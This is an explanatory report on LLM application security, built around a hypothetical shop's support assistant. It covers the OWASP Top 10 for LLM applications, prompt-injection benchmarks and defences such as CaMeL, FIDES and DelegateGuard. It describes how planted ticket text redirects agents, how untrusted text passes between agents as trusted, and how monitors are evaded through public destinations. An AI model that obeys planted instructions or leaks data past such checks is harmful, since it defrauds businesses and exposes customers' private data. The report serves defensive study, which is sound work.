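*OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) takes the order below from the official document. On 12 August, OWASP's main page for the list still showed the 2025 edition as the latest.

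| 2026 | 2025 | Entry | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Text in a ticket changes what the assistant does |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | A customer sees a stranger's address |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The assistant can delete orders that it only needs to look up |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A bought-in connector contains hostile code |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone plants false examples in the training data |
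| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | A visitor runs up the model bill |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | The assistant invents a refund rule and acts on it |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | A visitor extracts the refund rules |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | A search gives a clerk the Harwick contract |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | A ticket summary runs code in a clerk's browser |

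Access-control bypass has no entry of its own. The order-lookup flaw would probably count as disclosure, and a forbidden refund as excessive agency. Unbounded consumption also includes copying a model by querying it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

The list covers models as components of an application. OWASP's separate list for agents covers models that act through tools, so the shop's developers need both.

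### Why prompt injection came first with so few incidents

Prompt injection ranks first in the OWASP top ten because of the vote. It would not have made the list on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes the gap between the vote and the incident counts to a "defense effect", in which companies work so hard to block injection that few successful attacks reach a public database.

The counts can't confirm this explanation, because a company that blocks a thousand hostile tickets adds no more to the database than one that never receives any. Some evidence also counts against it. The EchoLeak researchers got past Microsoft's classifier, and three teams took data from Agentforce through public forms within about a year, so large vendors' defences were not stopping capable attackers. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning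 to detect them. Defences outside the model could still account for part of the low count.

Another possible explanation is that vulnerability databases record flaws in products, mainly so that other users can install a fix. If a hostile ticket led the shop's own assistant to pay a stranger, the theft would probably never get an entry, because no other company would be running the same software. Some flaws in widely used products don't get an entry either. In 2025, for example, Anthropic paid a researcher for reporting a severe flaw but didn't publish an advisory.

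This explanation also has a weakness. Vulnerability databases record familiar coding flaws well, so their data should have favoured improper output handling, but it fell further than any other entry. Perhaps the voters ranked it low enough to outweigh the data, or the classifiers put those flaws in other categories.

Injection may also be missing because OWASP classified incidents by their consequences. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) says a diagram in the OWASP document arranges the ten risks in three rings. The outer ring contains injection, supply chain and poisoning, which are ways into a system. The middle ring contains risks that make an attack worse, such as excessive agency. The centre contains the final harms, which are disclosure, consumption and misinformation.

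If a hostile ticket makes the assistant email a hundred customers' addresses to a stranger and the shop never finds the ticket, the shop's report will describe only the leaked addresses, and a classifier will probably count the incident as a disclosure. The counts for each type of harm depend heavily on how incidents are labelled. According to Claw Times, OWASP's review of eight incidents from early 2026 put a single breach of Mexican government agencies under excessive agency, sensitive information disclosure and tool misuse.

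The idea that incidents are filed by consequence best fits the rest of the ranking, since disclosure, excessive agency and misinformation all ranked high in the incident record. But all three can happen without injection, as happened with the PixelLeak screenshots. OWASP could test the idea by labelling cause and effect separately in a random sample of the 6,639 records. To test whether defences had reduced injection incidents, it would need to know how many injection attempts companies had blocked.

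### Where votes and incidents agree

Practitioners' votes closely match the incident record on two risks, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, but sources differ on which match is closer. Invicti says that sensitive information disclosure is the only entry on which the two fully match. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity says the match is clearest for excessive agency. Zenity sells security for agents, so that ranking suits its business. The votes are also not fully independent of the incident record, because many of the voters had probably read about some of the same incidents.

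Excessive agency climbed three places in the OWASP Top 10, although OWASP added little to its entry. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column by a Japanese IT company, takes this to mean that a risk experts had already described was now occurring in practice. OWASP added more to the injection entry, which now includes text planted in a support ticket that makes a model use its higher permissions to do something the attacker couldn't do directly.

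The vote and the incident record differ most on misinformation. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it was near the top of the incident record, which raised it from ninth to seventh. OWASP takes it seriously because a wrong answer can now trigger a wrong action. For example, if the shop's assistant misreads the returns policy, it can refund hundreds of orders before anyone notices. The incident record may exaggerate the risk, though, because users can easily see and report a false answer, while a stolen address can go unnoticed.

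Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth. Advait Patel, who created an OWASP security tool, told ReversingLabs that the risks above it had become more urgent and that output handling had not become safe. The entry's scope grew to include programs that automatically fetch images or links in a model's output. A ranking shows only relative positions, so an entry can fall even while the number of attacks rises.

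### From a reported flaw to a confirmed loss

The word "incident" can refer to very different kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Reported vulnerability | One of the 295 GitHub advisories for LLM packages | The software had a flaw |
| Researcher's demonstration | EchoLeak | The attack worked on a real product |
| Attempted attack | The 35,000 sessions on Pillar Security's decoys | Somebody tried |
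| Confirmed loss | Nearly $1 million in model charges in the Jet Night case | A real victim suffered harm |

OWASP's figure of 7,714 includes records from vulnerability databases, which list flaws whether or not they have harmed anyone, so it is not a count of successful attacks.

Evidence that criminals use prompt injection is still limited. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing indirect injection tools to use against AI agents. This shows intent but doesn't establish that they have used the tools in attacks. The best-documented injection attacks on commercial products, including EchoLeak and SalesBleed, have no known victims.

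The clearest losses came from attacks other than prompt injection. The attackers in the Mexican case used Claude and related tools to look for weaknesses in government systems and develop ways to exploit them, and exposed about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data, according to Claw Times. The thieves who ran up bills of up to $1 million used stolen credentials. OWASP includes stolen credentials under unbounded consumption, which it ranks sixth, but the confirmed financial losses justify ranking them higher.

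Injection may be harmful even though it has no known victims, because data theft can go unnoticed. Owners eventually see the bill for stolen access, but they may never learn that somebody has copied a contract.

### Why nobody can calculate a rate

A useful rate would tell the shop how likely an application like its own is to suffer harm in a year:

rate = applications harmed during the year ÷ applications in use during the year

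Nobody has a reliable count of LLM applications or of how many have been harmed. There is no register of these applications, and many companies build them for internal use without announcing them. Incident counts are a poor measure of how many were harmed, because a single flaw in a popular package can affect thousands of applications, and a flaw that researchers find first may harm none. Even if each of OWASP's 6,639 classified incidents had affected a different application, those applications would make up 6.6 percent of a total of 100,000 but 0.07 percent of 10 million.

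Victims also can't report harms they haven't noticed, and two of the three organisations that Anthropic notified hadn't noticed the intrusions. Compulsory reporting would help with the harms that companies discover. A new European reporting duty began on 11 September 2026, but *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as aimed at other problems.

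A survey could avoid the need for a register by asking a random sample of companies whether they run an LLM application and whether it has caused a loss. Suppose 50 of 500 companies with such applications reported an "AI-related breach". The sampling error would be small, about 2.6 percentage points either side of 10 percent. The vagueness of "AI-related breach" would be a larger problem, because one company might count an employee who pasted a contract into a chatbot and another a phishing email that a criminal wrote with a model, though neither involves a flaw in the company's own application.

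A breach survey is useful only if it reports its questions, how it chose the companies and how many refused to answer. Companies that have suffered a breach may be more willing to take part, or their lawyers may forbid it. A security vendor that surveys its own customers may also overcount breaches, because those customers may have bought the product after an attack.

### How the shop can rank its own risks

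The shop can set its priorities without an industry-wide rate by asking about each weakness:

- **Access:** What could the application read or do?
- **Exposure:** Who can supply text or requests that reach this part of it?
- **Reversibility:** Could the shop undo the result?

The table applies these questions to an early version of the assistant, before the developers have added any of the checks.

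| Weakness | Access | Exposure | Reversibility | Repair order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup doesn't check who owns the order | Every customer's address | Anyone with an account | The shop can't take back an address | 1 |
| Ticket summaries can run code in a clerk's browser | Everything the clerk can do on the site | Anyone who files a ticket | The shop may recover some refunds, but not leaked data | 2 |
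| Refund tool pays any card up to £100 | The shop's money, £100 at a time | Anyone who files a ticket | The shop may recover some payments | 3 |
| Model spending has no cap | The shop's money | Any visitor | The shop probably can't recover the money, but an alert can limit the loss | 4 |
| Visitors can extract the £20 photograph rule | One refund rule | Any visitor | The shop can change the rule | 5 |

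Improper output handling is last on OWASP's list, but the shop ranks it second because clerks open every summary while logged in to an account that can approve refunds. This weakness might not exist at a company that displays model output only as plain text.

The middle of the ranking is debatable. A shop with thin profits might put the spending cap above the refund tool, because an attacker could run up a large bill overnight. It might also fix the cap first because that takes ten minutes. Scoring each answer and multiplying the scores would make the ranking look more precise without settling such disagreements.

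Eric's reading of OWASP's diagram supports starting with the consequences. Although attacks move from the outer ring to the centre, defenders start at the centre by deciding which final harm would be worst for them. For a hospital this might be the release of patients' records, and for a small shop, a bill it can't pay.

If the shop considers only attackers, it can underestimate the risk of a tool with low exposure. Strangers may be unable to use a tool restricted to managers, but the model can still misunderstand a manager's request. If that tool can permanently delete orders, the shop should give it a high priority and keep a backup.

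The shop also has to revise the ranking when the application changes, including when a supplier adds tools to a connector the shop already uses. A hostile ticket that could previously produce only an odd reply might then cause the application to publish the Harwick contract.

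## Can the model be made to resist, or must the protection lie outside it?

The shop can defend itself against a hostile ticket by choosing a model that is less likely to follow the ticket's instructions, or by limiting what the surrounding software will do when the model does follow them. A resistant model may still follow instructions that are worded the right way, and strict limits can stop the assistant from finishing legitimate work.

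### Training a model to rank instructions

Model providers train their models to rank instructions by source. The developer's system instructions come first, then the user's messages, then tool results and retrieved documents. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, describes the method. The training conversations include lower-ranked text that contradicts higher-ranked text, and the model learns to follow the higher-ranked text. If a ticket contains an instruction to pay a stranger, the shop's assistant should treat it as part of the complaint rather than as a command.

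A related method, SecAlign, trains the model on pairs of answers to the same poisoned input, teaching it to prefer the answer that does the user's task over the one that follows the planted text.

Training can help against attacks that checks on tool calls don't stop. In the job-site experiment, database controls couldn't stop a planted advertisement from making the chatbot deny that there were vacancies, but a model that ignored the advertisement's instructions would have answered correctly. Training also protects the shop without requiring it to build anything, although it can't guarantee that the model will never obey instructions in a ticket.

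### Detectors for planted instructions

A detector examines incoming text before the model reads it and removes or flags anything that looks like an injected instruction. Some detectors, such as PIGuard, are classifiers trained to recognise attacks. *ToolFence* (2026) describes another detector, PromptArmor, as a guardrail that developers can add to an existing agent without any training.

Support tickets are particularly hard for detectors because nearly every ticket asks for something. "Please send the refund to my new card" could come from an honest customer or a thief. Siu and colleagues argue that a detector that judges only the wording has to either block some honest requests or let some attacks through. To separate the two, a check needs to establish four things that the ticket's wording can't: whether the instruction came from an authenticated source, whether the agent is pursuing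 an authorised objective, whether the action serves that objective, and whether the data may go where the action sends it.

### What AgentDojo measures

Most studies of these defences use AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) report in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that it has 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks.

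A user task might be to pay a bill described in a file. An injection task is the attacker's goal, such as sending money to another account. The benchmark plants hostile text in data the agent will read, runs the agent, and checks whether it completed each task. Researchers usually pair each user task with every injection task in the same environment.

They report the attack success rate alongside the share of user tasks completed, which they call utility. An agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless.

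AgentDojo's standard attacks have fixed wording, so a detector can do well by recognising that wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds an adaptive attacker. A second model rewrites the hostile text over six rounds, and after each round it receives only the number of attacks that succeeded.

### Attack success rates in 2026

The table shows Ma and colleagues' results for agents without any added defence. They tested 389 combinations of user task and attack in the bank, Slack and travel environments.

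| Model | Fixed attack | Adapted attack, six rounds | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% | 34.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.6% | 16.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.9% | 8.7% | 77.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% | 1.8% | 70.2% |

The adapted attack sometimes did worse than the fixed one because the rules required it to differ from every attack it started with. GPT-5.4 mini resisted the fixed attack far better than the older GPT-4o mini, but the test can't show how much of the difference came from instruction ranking. The models tested are all inexpensive ones that a shop might choose for support, so the results are weak evidence about flagship models.

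Claude Haiku 4.5's 1.8 percent is seven successful attacks in 389 cases. That may still be too many if a stranger can file any number of tickets. If each ticket had an independent 1.8 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed is about 84 percent. Real attempts aren't independent. The chance could be lower because a model that resists one version of an attack may resist similar ones, or higher because an attacker learns from each failure.

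A score of zero on familiar attacks is also weak evidence of resistance. *The Devil is in the Context* (November 2026) reports that no attack succeeded on a selection of AgentDojo's original cases, with or without a defence. On newly written cases, the attack success rate was 17.5 percent for both the undefended agent and a 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model. The two agents probably use different base models, so the equal rates don't show that SecAlign's training was useless.

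### Defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks had success rates above 90 percent against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. They assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, whereas Ma and colleagues' attacker had six rounds. An attacker would probably put less effort into stealing a £35 refund than into attacking a bank.

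Six rounds of adapting the attacks weakened several detectors. PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o mini, but 28 percent of adapted attacks got through. PIGuard also removed text the agent needed, which reduced the share of tasks completed from 66.7 to 43.9 percent.

PromptArmor did better in *The Devil is in the Context*, where it reduced attack success from 17.5 to 7.5 percent while the agent completed 90 percent of its tasks. A DeBERTa-based classifier also reduced attack success to 7.5 percent, but the agent completed only 40 percent of its tasks. All the published percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so a single case would change a result by about 2.5 percentage points.

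A simpler measure is to repeat the user's request after the untrusted text. *CapLite* (2026) tested this on eight models, and 969 of 7,432 attacks (about 13 percent) still succeeded.

The risk also depends on how much the user's request leaves open. Ma and colleagues compared requests that specified every detail with requests that left the choice of action to outside text. In the shop, a clerk might ask the assistant to refund a particular order, or to carry out the requests in her ticket queue. When PIGuard protected GPT-4o mini, adapted attacks succeeded in 17.3 percent of fully specified cases and 54.2 percent of open ones. There were only 24 open cases, but the undefended agent showed the same pattern. When the user asks the agent to follow outside text, an attacker can write an entry that looks like ordinary work.

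### CaMeL on a support ticket

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a defence that doesn't depend on recognising hostile text. It builds on Willison's proposal to use two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted material. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works.

Suppose a clerk asks the shop's assistant to deal with ticket 812, refund the order if the item arrived damaged, and tell the customer. The planning model might write this program:

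```
ticket  = read_ticket(812)
number  = ask_reader(ticket, "Which order is this about?")
damaged = ask_reader(ticket, "Did it arrive damaged?")
order   = look_up_order(number)
if damaged:
    refund(order, order.original_card)
    email(order.customer, "Your refund is on its way.")
```

1. **Planning.** The planning model reads the clerk's request and the tool descriptions. It writes the program before anyone opens the ticket.
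2. **Reading.** The software runs the program and keeps the ticket in a variable that the planning model can't see. A second model, which has no tools, reads the ticket and answers the two questions.
3. **Labelling.** The software records where each value came from and who may read it. The order number came from the ticket, so it carries a label showing that an outsider supplied it. Anything the software derives from that number carries the label too.
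4. **Checking.** Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with the shop's policy. For example, the policy might require that a refunded order belongs to the person who filed the ticket, and that everyone who receives an email may read all its contents.

If the ticket contains a hidden instruction to email last month's orders to a stranger, the reading model may try to follow it. But the model can only return text, and the program has no code that sends the orders anywhere. Outside text can still determine whether the program takes the refund branch, but it can't add a new branch.

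The ownership check is still necessary because the ticket can still supply a stranger's order number. A false claim of damage can also still result in a refund. If a customer uses the assistant directly, her message becomes the request the model plans from, so her login has to limit what any plan can do.

The fixed plan also makes the assistant less flexible. If the customer wants a replacement instead of a refund, the program above has no line for it. *ToolFence* found CaMeL significantly slower than prompt-based or filtering defences, partly because the planning model has to write a whole program.

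### When one protected agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that agents that each use CaMeL can still be unsafe together. They asked an orchestrator to send a summary of job applicants to a co-worker on Slack. One sub-agent could search the applicant database, and another could send Slack messages and emails. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

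The orchestrator and the database agent followed their plans. The orchestrator then put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as trusted, and its planning model added a line that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The researchers call this boundary laundering because the text loses its untrusted status as it passes between agents.

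The repair, multi-CaMeL, sends the instruction and the untrusted data separately and keeps the labels attached. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The difference between 0.2 percent and zero may understate the value of the repair, since an attacker who knows about the boundary can target it. The agents in these tests had no policies for checking tool arguments, so the results measure only how well the plan was protected.

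### Microsoft's FIDES

With FIDES, a design by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, the model chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole plan first. The software labels each piece of data with the people who may read it and the people who could have written it. When it combines x and y, it combines the labels as well:

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(x, y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

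If the assistant summarises the Harwick contract together with a stranger's email to the shop's buyers, only the buyers may read the summary, which is labelled to show that the stranger could have influenced it.

Two rules then apply to tool calls. An action with serious consequences may run only if its inputs are trusted, and data may be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Under the first rule alone, one untrusted ticket could stop the assistant from doing anything important for the rest of the conversation. To prevent this, FIDES replaces untrusted text with a variable name before the planning model reads it.

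Sometimes the model needs to know something about the hidden text before it can choose the next step. FIDES can then ask a separate model without tools for an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer lets the ticket's writer control only one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction. The shop's policy could accept such an answer as grounds for opening a refund claim.

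FIDES tracks the data itself, but not everything an outsider could infer from the assistant's actions. For example, if the assistant contacted a courier only about orders over £500, the courier could work out from each message that the order was above that price.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The basic agent allowed 152 successful injections, and FIDES allowed none when it enforced its policies. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful injections against FIDES, but the researchers inspected them and rejected all three, for reasons such as the policy permitting the action.

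They also labelled data as untrusted wherever AgentDojo was known to plant attacks. The shop does not know in advance where attacks will appear, and any field it wrongly marked as trusted would give an attacker a way in.

The next table shows the share of user tasks completed when nobody attacked.

| Environment | Basic agent, no policy checks | Basic agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
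|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Bank | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The simple average falls from 84 to 42 percent when the basic agent has to follow the policies, and FIDES raises it only to 50 percent. A stronger model helps, because many failures came from GPT-4o mishandling the variables. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks.

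Other failures happen because the policies work as intended. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and follow its instructions precisely. An agent can't do that safely unless the user is willing to trust whoever wrote the notice.

### Comparing defences on the same models

The next table compares defences against Ma and colleagues' adapted attacks on the two most resistant models they tested. The reminder restates the user's request. In Progent, a model writes a policy from the request, and software checks every tool call against that policy. In each cell, the first figure is the attack success rate and the second is the share of user tasks completed when there is no attack.

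| Defence | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% / 77.2% | 1.8% / 70.2% |
| Reminder | 2.1% / 80.7% | 1.0% / 68.4% |
| PIGuard | 5.1% / 47.4% | 0.8% / 47.4% |
| Progent | 1.5% / 73.7% | 0.5% / 63.2% |
| CaMeL | 1.8% / 52.6% | 0.5% / 40.4% |

On these figures alone, the shop would have little reason to choose CaMeL. With Claude Haiku 4.5, five fewer attacks succeeded in 389 cases than with no defence, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. A reminder adds almost no overhead and did nearly as well.

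The case for CaMeL is stronger when the model itself resists attacks poorly. With GPT-4o mini, adapted attacks succeeded 40.4 percent of the time against the reminder and never against CaMeL, although the agent using CaMeL completed only 26.3 percent of its tasks. A more determined attacker may find wording that defeats a reminder, but hostile text cannot add a line to a plan the model has already written. All of CaMeL's failures were in the travel environment, where hostile text may be able to change a recommendation without changing the plan.

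Peters-Gill and colleagues found that multi-CaMeL tended to reduce task completion less as models improved. Ma and colleagues' results for CaMeL itself are less clear. Of the five models they tested, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed the most tasks without a defence, 89.5 percent, but it completed only 38.6 percent with CaMeL.

Progent looks like a good compromise in the table, but it did much worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. GPT-4o mini completed 46.7 percent of those tasks without a defence and 6.7 percent with Progent. The shop would therefore have to test any of these defences on its own tickets.

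### DelegateGuard and destinations that outsiders can see

Any policy has to permit some actions, and an attacker may be able to misuse those. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) examines this limit with a monitor for agents that delegate work. Every tool call, message to another agent and memory write has to pass through the monitor, which contains no language model.

Each agent holds a grant that specifies its holder, its purpose, the kinds of data and operations it covers, the destinations it allows, and how many more times the agent may delegate. As in *Bounded Agents*, an agent can pass on only a narrower grant. Cancelling a grant also cancels every grant derived from it.

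The researchers tested the monitor on five kinds of office work using Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model. The monitor reduced the number of attacked runs that leaked data from 38 of 45 to nine. With the monitor in place, the agents also completed all 45 runs that had no attack. All nine leaks happened in code review, where the agent was supposed to post comments that outsiders could read.

The researchers prove that a monitor of this kind can't prevent such leaks. Suppose the monitor's decision depends on the holder h, purpose p, data label L, operation o, destination s and chain of grants c, but not on the content or length of the message:

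decision = f(h, p, L, o, s, c)

If two messages have the same six values, the function f must give the same answer for both, even if one is harmless and the other contains a secret. It has to allow the harmless message, because the agent is authorised to post to that destination, so it also allows the one containing the secret. Anyone who can see the destination can then read the secret.

The shop's assistant might answer customers' questions on a kettle's public product page. The monitor would treat "It holds 1.7 litres" and "The supplier pays £9 for each cracked one" as the same action if both had the same label.

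The proof depends on that condition. One label may cover both harmless and secret material, and some of the tests let the agent declare its own labels. If software tracked the £9 from the contract, as CaMeL and FIDES are designed to do, the second message would be labelled as readable only by buyers, and the monitor could refuse it.

Limiting how much information a message can carry reduces a leak but doesn't end it. If the assistant could post only one of 16 standard answers, each post could carry at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits. That is enough to reveal any whole number from 0 to 15, such as Harwick's £9.

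Tran-Truong and colleagues also tried a monitor that searched outgoing messages for the secret itself. It stopped every leak, but the agents completed only 20 percent of their legitimate tasks, because customers and staff often need to receive confidential data. The paper recommends combining grants, which specify who may send what where, with a content check for destinations that outsiders can see.

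The monitor also depends on accurate grants. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside destination to the initial grant, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded. A developer at the shop could create the same weakness by adding an address for testing and forgetting to remove it.

### Human approval

A clerk can recognise some problems that a policy misses, such as a £900 refund for a £35 kettle. Approval works best when clerks are rarely asked to decide and the screen shows the order's owner, the amount and the destination card. The software should take these details from the order record, because a summary by the model could repeat the attacker's false claims.

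Costa and colleagues warn that frequent approval requests can cause confirmation fatigue, in which people approve without reading, and that attackers can manipulate the person who approves. Suppose the assistant makes 300 tool calls a day and a clerk spends 20 seconds checking each one, or 100 minutes in total. If one call in 3,000 is hostile, she sees one about every ten days and has little reason to expect it to be the next. If only refunds above £100 needed her approval, she might have five decisions a day and could check each one properly.

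She can also catch only the problems she recognises, and a draft that looks harmless can still leak a secret, as the suggested meeting date did in Bhatt and colleagues' example. The shop should therefore have software enforce the restrictions that can be written as rules, and ask a person about the exceptions.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a way to decide when an agent needs supervision. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties unless a person or another reliable check supervises it:

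- It processes input that an attacker could control.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its third property also covers changes such as refunds or deletions. The shop's assistant has all three properties because it reads tickets, searches customers' orders and pays refunds.

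Designers can easily apply the rule before anyone has measured how well a model resists attacks. But many useful agents need all three properties for ordinary work. The shop could read tickets and issue refunds in separate sessions, though some detail would be lost, or it could ask a clerk to approve every refund. If most tasks need approval, confirmation fatigue becomes a problem again.

An agent with only two of the properties can also cause harm. An assistant that reads public reviews and posts replies could publish a stranger's insults under the shop's name, even with no access to private data. The PixelLeak screenshots became public without any text from an attacker. The rule limits the damage from prompt injection, but an agent that satisfies it still needs narrow permissions.

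### Matching controls to causes

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend several layers of defence, and distinguish fixed software controls from measures that make the model more robust. For harmful actions, the shop should start with fixed controls, because software can check a tool call's arguments regardless of why the model made the call. A false statement in a reply may never go through such a check, so protection against it depends more on the model.

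| Harm | Control that addresses the cause | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A customer obtains a stranger's order or refund | Per-call authorisation, as in ScopeGate, with the customer's identity taken from her login | False claims about the customer's own order |
| Document search reveals a restricted file | Permission check before the search | Wrong labels, and files that were already open to too many people |
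| Hostile text sends private data out | A plan that outside text can't change, labels on data, and limits on outgoing traffic | Leaks through permitted destinations that outsiders can see |
| Hostile text changes what a reply says | Instruction ranking, a reminder of the user's request, and detectors | Attacks with new wording |
| Model output attacks a database, browser or server | Fixed queries, safe display of output, and a sandbox for code | Misuse of whatever the query or sandbox still permits |
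| Outsiders use paid computing | Token budgets in the application and a spending cap at the provider | An attacker who uses up the budget and shuts the service down |
| An agent exceeds its authority without an attack | Fewer tools, narrower credentials, and approval for rare, serious actions | Mistakes within the remaining permissions |
| Prompts, logs or training reveal confidential data | Sending and keeping less data, and training only on files that every user may read | Copies already held by a provider or another outsider |
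| A visitor extracts the system instructions | No passwords or permission rules in hidden context | Rivals who copy the wording |
| A rival copies a model's behaviour | Account checks, limits on use and contract terms | Answers collected through resellers or many small accounts |
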